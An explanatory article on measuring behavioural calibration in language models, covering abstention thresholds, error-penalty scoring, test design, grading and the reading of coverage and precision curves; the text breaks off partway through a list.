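# Behavioural calibration in language models: measuring coverage and precision across caution levels

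## What is behavioural calibration?

A language model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers a factual question when its answer is likely enough to be right for the stakes stated in the prompt, and otherwise says it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and others at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, introduced the term in an argument about hallucinations, the confident and plausible falsehoods that models produce. The underlying rule for deciding when an answer is worth giving is more than fifty years old.

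Suppose someone asks a model what year a small town's railway station opened. The model's best candidate is 1874, which has a 70% chance of being right. This means that over many questions on which the model has equally good grounds, its best candidate is right about seven times in ten. If the prompt adds "make your best guess", a reliable model replies "1874", because a wrong guess carries no penalty and this one is probably right. If the prompt instead adds "answer only if you are 90% sure", a reliable model replies "I don't know". It knows as much about the station as before, but a mistake now matters more. A model that replies "1874" in both cases is ignoring the 90% threshold, and one that replies "I don't know" in both cases is withholding the guess requested in the first prompt.

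Models do not always do this. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The phrase "if you know" also leaves unclear how confident the model must be before answering, which a stated percentage would specify.

### Coverage, precision and accuracy

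A few terms recur from here on.

- An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know".
- The caution level is the setting in the prompt that says how sure the model should be before it answers.
- Coverage is the number of questions the model answers, divided by the number of questions asked.
- Precision is the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions the model answers.
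- Accuracy is the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions asked.

Abstention is the least clearly defined of these. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum. A model may say that it cannot help, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or decline for lack of knowledge. It may also say that it cannot answer and then guess anyway, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. Anyone measuring coverage has to decide beforehand whether such a reply counts as an answer. Wen and colleagues also group refusals by whether they stem from the question (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), the model's own limits, or human values such as safety. Behavioural calibration concerns the chance of being right, so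 it does not cover refusals to give dangerous instructions.

Here is an invented example, in which a model receives the same 100 questions at two caution levels.

| Caution level | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make your best guess" | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| "Answer only if you are 90% sure" | 40 | 38 | 2 | 40% | 95% | 38% |

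Accuracy is always coverage times precision, because the number of questions answered cancels out:

right ÷ asked = (answered ÷ asked) × (right ÷ answered)

In the second row, accuracy is 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. In the first row, coverage is 100%, so accuracy and precision are equal. Forced-answer accuracy is a model's accuracy when it is instructed always to give a best guess. It is the natural baseline because it shows how much the model gets right when it has no option to decline. If a model abstains on every question, its precision is undefined because there are no answers to divide by, and it should not be treated as perfect.

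Older papers on classifiers mostly report selective risk, which is one minus precision. In the table, selective risk is 40% in the first row and 5% in the second.

### When does answering pay?

The phrase "90% sure" sounds like a matter of temperament, but a scoring scheme turns it into arithmetic. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

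p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. When p = t, the two choices are worth the same. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), the odds corresponding to probability t. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 because answers with a 0.9 chance of being right are right nine times for every time they are wrong, and the nine points gained exactly offset the nine lost.

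The station question, with its 70% candidate, comes out like this at the usual settings.

| Threshold t | Error penalty L | Expected score for answering "1874" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 | Abstain |

When t = 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. This is the "make your best guess" condition, and it is also how ordinary accuracy scoring works. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, reaching 99 at t = 0.99.

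For the 100 questions in the earlier table, answering everything scores 60 points when L = 0, while answering only 40 questions scores 38. When L = 9, answering everything scores 60 − 360 = −300, while answering only those 40 scores 38 − 18 = 20. Neither fixed policy does best at both caution levels. A model that changes its policy with the prompt scores 60 when L = 0 and 20 when L = 9.

A scheme can also reward abstention and leave errors unpunished. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* article that followed the preprint and added experiments on four frontier models, give 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then simply p, and abstaining earns t, so answering pays when p > t, exactly as before. To get from this scheme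 to the penalty scheme, subtract t from every score and divide by 1 − t:

- a right answer goes from 1 to (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1
- an abstention goes from t to 0
- a wrong answer goes from 0 to −t/(1 − t), which is −L.

Because the conversion only shifts and stretches the scale, it also leaves the ranking of models unchanged on a given set of questions at a given threshold. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is simpler. If abstaining earns 75% credit, readers can see at once that a guess is worthwhile only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right. With the penalty version, they have to work out that figure from a 3-point penalty for errors.

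The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, the value printed in the 2026 article. The error is large enough to change behaviour. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 2/3, so the 70% answer about the station has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. If a prompt asked for 75% confidence but announced a penalty of 2, a model that was 70% confident would have to abstain to follow the instruction, even though answering would give it a higher expected score.

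### Exams, classifiers and the reject option

Students have met this rule in exams with negative marking. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE examinations, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests, all of which have either penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. The thresholds in such exams can be quite low. If an exam has five options per question and deducts a quarter of a point for each error, the threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. This equals the chance that a blind guess is right, so guessing at random gains nothing on average. A candidate who can rule out one option has a 0.25 chance of being right and should guess, so the penalty deters very little except blind guessing.

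In pattern recognition, the option of making no decision is called the reject option, and the rule for using it is called Chow's rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rejection rule for a recognition system and related the system's error rate to its rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. A correct decision has a cost of 0, an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of c. The system should reject a case when p, the probability of the most likely class, is 1 − c or less, because deciding has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is lower than c only if p is above 1 − c. This is the same reasoning as before, with costs in place of points, so Chow's c equals 1 − t.

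A language model can therefore follow the rule perfectly at one threshold without estimating probabilities exactly, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system should decide only when the probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

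Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) add two conditions in their survey of this field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The penalty for rejecting has to lie between the penalties for being right and being wrong, and with two classes it should be below 0.5, because tossing a coin would otherwise have a lower expected penalty than rejecting. So in a yes-or-no task, only values of the threshold t above 0.5 have any effect. Open questions have no such minimum. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so even a mild caution level should make a model abstain if it has never seen the date.

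The other condition is harder to meet because Chow's rule assumes that the system has the true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is no longer appropriate when the system has to estimate them from data, as language models always do. A model that applies the stated threshold correctly may still lose points if its estimate of its chance of being right is poor.

The vocabulary of coverage and risk owes much to *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). The paper describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions: f makes the prediction for a case x, and g gives the probability that the system accepts the case instead of rejecting it. Coverage is the average value of g over all cases. Risk is the average loss on the accepted cases, calculated as the expected loss weighted by g and divided by coverage. If an error counts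 as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, this risk is one minus precision. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the relation between risk and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. A system that rejects every case makes no errors but is useless, so the practical problem is to reach a low risk while still answering a good share of cases.

Such a system can have either of two aims, which are easily confused. Chow's approach sets a penalty for rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts it with a design that sets a target for selective risk and then maximises coverage within that target, which avoids having to choose a penalty. The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same answers. Suppose that, of the 40 answers the model gave at the strict caution level, 30 were beyond real doubt and the other ten each had an 80% chance of being right. On average 38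 would be right, giving a precision of 95%, so a system with an error target of 10% would keep all 40. Under the rule for t = 0.9, the system should drop the ten doubtful answers, since each has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Dropping them raises the expected total from 20 points to 30.

The instruction "Answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore applies to each answer, so a precision above 90% does not prove that the model followed it.

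### The 2025 definition

Error penalties were familiar long before language models, and hallucination researchers had already used them. Kalai and colleagues proposed two changes. The first was to state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Most earlier evaluations applied the penalty only at the scoring stage, so the model could not take account of it. Kalai and colleagues name a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which used "risk-informing" prompts, as a notable exception. The second change was to add these instructions to the established benchmarks that developers already compete on, instead of building more hallucination tests. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues say that a question has an open rubric if it makes clear how errors and abstentions are scored, and a closed rubric if it does not.

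Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold in the prompt partly because test-takers can reasonably object to a penalty that nobody told them about. Stating it also makes comparisons between models more informative. When the penalty is hidden, the choice of penalty decides the ranking, because a light penalty favours bold models and a heavy one favours cautious models. No model is then best in general unless it is always right. When the prompt states the threshold, one way of behaving is best at every setting, and a single model can in principle behave that way. The choice of thresholds therefore matters less, and Kalai and colleagues say it could even be random.

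They named this best strategy behavioural calibration. At each stated threshold, the model says "I don't know" to the questions where its probability of being right is below the threshold, and answers the rest. The preprint's definition reverses the inequality, with "greater than the target" where the rule needs "less than", but the surrounding formulas make the intended meaning clear. Three months later, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) correctly stated that the model should say "I don't know" if its confidence is less than the target, which may change with the context.

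Behavioural calibration can be tested by asking a model questions at several thresholds and comparing its accuracy and error rates across them. The test doesn't require looking inside the model or asking it for a probability. Kalai and colleagues, who proposed it along with the definition, left open whether existing models would pass.

### How it differs from ordinary calibration

Calibration in the ordinary sense is a property of reported probabilities. Kalai and colleagues take the definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 required that it rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

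That definition does not cover how a model should use its probabilities. Suppose a model replies "1874, and I am 70% confident" to every version of the station question, including the one that asks for an answer only above 90% confidence. If its 70% answers are right 70% of the time, its ordinary calibration is perfect, but its behavioural calibration is poor because it answered where the prompt told it to abstain. Conversely, a model may answer and abstain in the right places even if it never states a probability, or states poorly calibrated ones when asked.

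The point at which the model changes its behaviour connects the two ideas. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a perfectly calibrated model switches between abstaining and answering exactly where its confidence equals the instructed threshold. We can therefore use a model's behaviour across many thresholds to infer a probability that it never states. If a model answers the station question at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.75, it is acting as though its chance of being right is between 0.5 and 0.75. With a single threshold, as in Chow's rule, the model only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one value, whereas a series of closely spaced thresholds requires nearly as much information as an explicit forecast.

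Kalai and colleagues point out that auditing behaviour also avoids a technical problem. A model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and one fact can be worded in an enormous number of ways ("1874", "it opened in 1874", "the year was 1874"), so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the probability of the fact. An auditor of behaviour only needs to see whether the model answered and whether the answer was right.

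Neither kind of calibration guarantees that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every day, say a 30% chance of rain, passes Dawid's test without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct would answer all 100 at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. That is correct behaviour given the information it has, but it makes the model useless at the strict setting. The model in the earlier table has the same forced-answer accuracy of 60% but still answers 40 questions at the strict setting, 38 of them correctly.

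## How is the test run?

The test needs a set of questions with known answers, a prompt with one line that states the caution level, and a reliable way to sort the replies. It has five steps.

1. Choose questions that have one short, checkable answer and that range from easy to hard for the model.
2. Fix three to ten caution levels. One of them must be t = 0, the instruction to make a best guess every time.
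3. Put every question to the model at every level, each time in a fresh conversation, and change only the line that states the level.
4. Grade each reply as correct, wrong or abstained.
5. Compute coverage and precision at each level, with an interval around each figure.

### Choosing questions and levels

The questions need to vary in difficulty. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on every question, it should answer everything at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so its results will look just like those of a model that ignores the instruction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Questions that were hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's, so it is worth checking forced-answer accuracy before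 running the other levels.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a finer check of difficulty. GPT-4o answered each question 20 times, with the options in varying order, and the share of correct answers became the question's difficulty score. A good question set has many questions with middling scores.

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in its original free-text form, which requires a grader. *Causal Evidence* turned SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options, plus a fifth for abstaining. The model replied with a single digit, so grading was trivial. But, as in a yes-or-no task, the model can be right by luck. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct, so the model should never abstain at thresholds below 0.25.

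Kalai and colleagues set the levels at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, while the multiple-choice experiment went from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The two extremes help check whether the model has read the instruction, since it should answer everything at 0% and nothing at 100%. Wang and colleagues instead varied the error penalty, up to 100. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 only moves the threshold from 0.91 to 0.99, so it is better to space the levels by threshold. Each extra level requires another full run of the question set, and the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, which covered four models and also tested a method for reducing hallucinations, cost $2,778.56.

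The prompt has to state the t = 0 level explicitly. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues didn't mention scoring, and 1.5% when they told it to guess.

The t = 0 run also gives a rough idea of what the model would have said where it abstained at a stricter level. In the multiple-choice experiment, GPT-4o's original choice was still its leading candidate in about 82% of cases after the prompt changed to allow abstention. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage selective answering, got the withheld answer more directly by telling the model to add its best guess after any "I don't know", in the same reply. However, this instruction may make the model abstain more readily, because it can still offer its answer when it does.

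Each question needs a fresh conversation at each caution level because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. Sampling settings, access to tools and the amount of reasoning should stay the same across levels. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning budget of a model called s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). With more reasoning, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on questions without an answer, and on one set it abstained less. If the budget changed along with the caution level, the tester could not separate their effects.

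### Four ways to state the caution level

Researchers have used four kinds of instruction. In these invented examples, the last three all set t = 0.75.

| Instruction | Example | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | "Answer only if you are sure." | How sure is sure enough, and whether its answer qualifies |
| Error penalty | "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and 'I don't know' scores 0." | The threshold, 3/(1 + 3), and whether its answer exceeds it |
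| Abstention reward | "A right answer earns 1 point, 'I don't know' earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0." | That the reward is the threshold, and whether its answer exceeds it |
| Percentage threshold | "Answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right." | Whether its answer exceeds the threshold |

**Plain warning.** In one of their prompts, Zong and colleagues told models, "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" They tested it on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.2%. Because the prompt set no threshold, we can't say how many questions each model should have answered, although Llama's figure looks far too low given that it got about three in ten right when asked without the warning.

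A warning can also give a model reasons to abstain other than doubt about the facts. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the warning ended with "It's better to be safe than sorry" but also told the model that some questions might have no correct option. Every question had one, but a model might have abstained because the warning suggested otherwise.

**Error penalty.** The prompt used by Wang and colleagues offered "+1 for a correct answer, −λ for an incorrect answer" and 0 for abstaining, with a number in place of λ. They left out the confidence threshold to see whether models would adapt their own decision rule. This makes a failure harder to diagnose, because the model may misjudge its chance of being right, fail to turn the penalty into a threshold, or do both correctly and still answer. The instruction to "Provide your best answer in your own words"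 may also have discouraged abstaining. A second version of the prompt kept this instruction but added advice to abstain when not confident enough.

**Abstention reward.** In their main experiments, Zong and colleagues offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p > 0.7. This threshold is higher than 0.4 because wrong answers lose a point.

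Scoring schemes with the same threshold may affect a model differently. Kalai and colleagues found in a small comparison that error penalties and abstention rewards gave similar results. But Zong and colleagues found GPT-5 mini much more sensitive to the size of the reward than to the size of the penalty. Anyone who switches schemes should rerun the whole test.

**Percentage threshold.** The multiple-choice experiment told the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without printing the number, and to answer if it was "more than T % confident". Stating the threshold as a percentage removes the conversion step, so this is the most direct test of whether a model can apply a caution level. To abstain, the model had to ask an "oracle LLM" for advice. A model may defer to a perfect expert more readily than it admits ignorance, so the results might not carry over to tests where it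 abstains by saying "I don't know".

A prompt can also state both the scoring scheme and the confidence threshold it implies. Kalai and colleagues give an example with a penalty of 1, followed by "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". This seems the best default, because it gives the model both a rule and a reason for it. Running the penalty and percentage versions separately on the same questions helps show why a model fails. A model that does well with percentages and badly with penalties probably has trouble converting penalties into thresholds.

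### Do real users state a threshold?

The main objection to the test is that users rarely state a threshold, so a model might follow every stated threshold and still misjudge how careful to be in ordinary use. The test also does not measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions with a closed rubric are more realistic, and add that such questions could measure this ability with suitable scoring.

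Without a stated confidence threshold, the right behaviour is undefined and the tester can't grade the reply. With the 70% candidate from the railway station example, the model should answer for a pub quiz but not for an engraved plaque. If the prompt mentions neither use, answering and declining are both defensible, and the score depends on which use the tester had in mind. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift.

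The objection does limit what a good result means, because following a stated threshold does not show that a model can infer an unstated one. A bad result is more informative, because a model that answers at 70% confidence when told to require 90% is unlikely to do better when it has to guess the requirement. The objection also matters less for products built on a model, since the developer can put a threshold in the standing instructions that users never see. Testers who want to know a model's default behaviour can add a run with no caution line and report it separately.

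### Grading the replies

Free-text answers usually need a second language model to grade them. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 with SimpleQA's standard grading prompt. They warn that such graders make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Wang and colleagues use one model call to extract the final answer or record an abstention, and another to compare the extracted answer with the reference. This should help because the second call leaves out any explanation that could make a wrong answer persuasive.

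Simple text matching can give credit to a reply that doesn't settle on one answer. In a preliminary experiment, Zong and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer, or the reference answer contained it. Under that rule, if the question is when a station opened, "1874 or 1876" is correct if either year is right. The grading instructions should include a rule that a reply offering several candidates is wrong.

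Grading errors distort measured precision most at strict levels, where the model makes few mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 95 right, and the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average the grader will pass 95 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.05 = 90.5 answers, so a precision of 95% will look like 90.5%. At a threshold of 0.9, that could make a clear pass look borderline. The remedy is to check by hand every answer the grader rejected at the strict levels and a random sample of those it accepted, and to publish the grader's error rate.

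Hedged replies are harder to classify. "It was probably 1874" is an answer, but "I'm not certain, possibly 1874" could count as an answer or an abstention. The simplest rule is to treat a reply as an answer if it offers a candidate, unless the prompt asked for a guess after abstaining. Requiring a fixed word for abstentions, such as ABSTAIN, is better still because it leaves the grader less to interpret.

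A grader built for another purpose may separate answers from abstentions incorrectly for this test. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. Their grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a grader mistook 12% of answers for abstentions and 12% of abstentions for answers, a real fall in coverage from 100% to 40% would appear as a fall from 88% to about 42%. The model would seem less responsive to the caution level than it was, and would seem to abstain on some questions even when it had answered them all.

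Graders should also see only the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. When the grader also read the reasoning, it was more likely to record abstentions on questions the model should have answered.

### Wording and unrelated refusals

Results from a single prompt may reflect its wording more than the model's ability. The percentage prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 until the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% level. Choosing a prompt this way is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a threshold at all, but it would overstate how well the model follows an ordinary instruction. Running several paraphrases and reporting the spread gives a fairer estimate. Testers who want to use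 only one paraphrase should choose it using questions that are not in the main test.

A model's readiness to abstain could vary with the wording of a prompt even if its accuracy does not. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of a prompt and found that its error rate and the quality of its stated confidence barely changed, but both measures cover only answers the model had to give.

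Behavioural calibration does not cover refusals on grounds of safety or privacy, but if the grader records them as abstentions, the model looks more cautious than it is. The t = 0 run helps to find these refusals, because a model that still declines after being told to guess probably has some other reason. These cases are usually few enough to read one by one. At t = 0, Kalai and colleagues found non-answers on 0.4% of questions for o4-mini and 1.5% for GPT-5-mini. The tester can report coverage with and without these refusals. Blank replies, and replies that break off before the answer, belong in a separate count of failures.

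### Unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer for the model to find. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. AbstentionBench contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, in six overlapping groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions with a false premise
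- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions that leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight
- questions whose intended meaning is unclear.

Unanswerable questions are counted separately because a definite answer to one has no chance of being right, so the model should abstain at every level above t = 0. At t = 0, the instruction to guess makes little sense for these questions. Counting them together with ordinary questions would distort both coverage and precision. Suppose a model answers all of 100 ordinary questions at every level and gets 60 right, for a coverage of 100% and a precision of 60%. If 25 unanswerable questions are added and the model declines them all, its coverage falls to 80%. It then looks somewhat cautious, although its behaviour still doesn't change with the threshold. If it answers them all, its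 precision falls to 48%, although it does just as well on the ordinary questions as before.

For the separate count, Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. They also measure abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Both measures are necessary because a model that abstains on everything has perfect recall. Abstention precision differs from precision as defined here, which concerns answers.

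Some of the questions come in pairs, which makes the comparison especially clean. Each pair consists of an original mathematics or science problem and a version with the background information removed. A model that solves the original and abstains on the shortened version has detected that information is missing.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs of detecting that a problem has no solution, but do not state this in their answers. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems, but its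 case for counting these questions separately does not depend on those scores.

The labels can also go out of date. A question about last month's election is unanswerable for a model whose training ended a year ago, but a newer model, or an old one with web search, may be able to answer it. Testers need to recheck such labels for each model.

### How many answers are enough?

Precision rests on the number of questions the model answered, which may be far smaller than the number asked. For a precision of p measured on n answers, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

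1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 95 right out of 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.043, or about 4 points either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula is unreliable for small samples because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages follow a bell curve when samples are large. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. Standard statistical software can compute both.

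| Right answers | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 95 of 100 | 91% to 99% | 89% to 98% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 94% to 96% | 93% to 96% |

Ten answers give almost no information about precision. Even if all ten are correct, the true precision could be 75%, which would be a clear failure at t = 0.9. A large question set can still leave too few answers. When Llama answered 0.2% of PopQA's 14,267 questions, only about 30 answers remained, and Zong and colleagues report an error rate of 12% with a margin of 11 points.

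The strictest caution level determines how many questions the test needs, because the model answers the fewest there. Estimating a precision of 95% with a margin of error of 2 points takes about 460 answers. If the model is likely to answer a fifth of the questions at that level, the test needs about 2,300 questions. Wang and colleagues used 128 questions per penalty setting for two of their three sets. At a coverage of 50%, that gives a margin of about 9 points, which is enough to detect a large change in coverage but not a small one.

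Asking the same question repeatedly can't replace asking more questions, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Ten replies to each of ten questions are therefore not a hundred independent results. Bowyer and colleagues describe a similar problem with groups of questions about the same passage of text, where ignoring the grouping makes the intervals too narrow.

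Comparisons between two caution levels can be more exact because the same questions are asked at both. Suppose coverage falls from 60% to 57% on 1,000 questions. If the two runs had used different questions, the margin on the difference would be about 4.3 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance. But if the questions are the same, and 40 went from answered to abstained while 10 went the other way, the margin is about 1.4 points and the fall is clearly real. Comparing question by question also works for average scores, but not directly for precision, because the model answers a different selection of questions at each level.

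## How are the coverage and precision curves read?

The test gives a coverage and a precision at each caution level, which form two curves when plotted against the threshold t. Generally, coverage should fall as t rises, while precision should rise and stay above t.

Four invented models show how the curves look when behavioural calibration succeeds and when it fails. Each model receives the same 1,000 questions at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four have a forced-answer accuracy of 50%, so they would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

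- Model A is selective. It declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong, and declines more of them as the threshold rises.
- Model B abstains as often as A but picks the questions at random.
- Model C almost ignores the instruction.
- Model D has one cautious mode, which it uses at every threshold above 0.

This table gives the number of right answers out of the number of questions answered.

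| Model | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 of 1,000 | 375 of 500 | 219 of 250 | 95 of 100 |
| B | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 | 125 of 250 | 50 of 100 |
| C | 500 of 1,000 | 495 of 980 | 492 of 970 | 489 of 960 |
| D | 500 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The next table shows coverage, precision and a penalised score calculated from the counts, with an error penalty L of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points at the four caution levels.

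| Model | Measure | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coverage | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| | Precision | 50% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| | Score | 500 | 250 | 126 | 50 |
| B | Coverage | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| | Precision | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| | Score | 500 | 0 | −250 | −400 |
| C | Coverage | 100% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| | Precision | 50% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
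| | Score | 500 | 10 | −942 | −3,750 |
| D | Coverage | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| | Precision | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| | Score | 500 | 90 | 80 | 50 |

B's coverage curve is identical to A's, so a tester who looked only at how often the models abstained would think them equally good. The precision curve shows that B is worse, because it stays flat at 50%. A random selection of answers is right as often, on average, as the whole set. Even so, B gives only 50 wrong answers at t = 0.9, compared with 500 at t = 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, warn against comparing models by their hallucination rate, the share of all questions they answer wrongly, because a model can lower that rate by withholding answers at random.

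Both of C's curves are nearly flat. Its precision curve looks like B's, but the reason may be different. At t = 0.9, C declined 40 questions, and when forced to answer them, it got 29 wrong. C may be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones but seldom decline to answer. A flat precision curve is evidence that a model is bad at telling them apart only where coverage has fallen.

D has excellent precision, and at t = 0.9 it matches A exactly. Its problem is coverage, which drops to 10% and stays there. At t = 0.5, D declines 400 more questions than A. A gets 280 of those right and 120 wrong, so D misses out on a net gain of 160 points.

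### The ideal curve

A's figures come from a simple formula. Suppose the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so that as many questions have a chance between 10% and 20% as between 80% and 90%. Suppose also that the model's confidence is calibrated, so it knows these chances. At threshold t it answers every question with a chance above t, which is a share 1 − t of them all. The chances for those questions run evenly from t to 1, so their average is the midpoint:

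coverage = 1 − t

precision = (1 + t)/2

At t = 0.5 this gives 50% coverage and 75% precision, and at t = 0.9 it gives 10% coverage and 95% precision. The ideal score per question is (1 − t)/2, which comes to 250 points on 1,000 questions at t = 0.5.

Ideal precision lies above t because t is a minimum for each answer, while precision is an average over all of them. Similarly, if a fairground ride has a minimum height of 140 cm, its riders will average more than 140 cm. A precision of exactly 90% at t = 0.9 is therefore below the ideal. If the chances of being correct are evenly spread across questions, a model reaches 90% precision by answering every question with a chance above 0.8, and half of those answers fall short of the required 0.9.

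The ideal curves depend on how a model's confidence is spread. A model with 100% confidence in 500 of its answers and 0% in the other 500 should give only the first 500 at every level above 0, with a precision of 100%, so its coverage curve should be flat across those levels. D's behaviour would also be correct if 100 of its answers each had a 95% chance of being right and the other 900 each had a 45% chance, because it should then give only those 100 at t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. D's behaviour is wrong only because its chances, like A's, are evenly spread.

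In a real test, nobody knows the spread in advance. A tester can distinguish the two versions of D by adding a level at t = 0.4, where the blameless version would answer all 1,000 questions. The tester could also look for a signal, such as agreement between repeated attempts, that identifies a group of declined questions on which the model is usually right.

A precision below t is easier to interpret. If t is 90% and every answer has more than a 90% chance of being right, precision cannot be 80%, except by bad luck in a small sample. So if precision is clearly below t, either the model's confidence was too high or it did not follow the threshold.

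### Three abilities behind the curves

A model needs three separate abilities to produce A's curves:

- ranking, which means telling answers that are likely to be right from answers that are likely to be wrong
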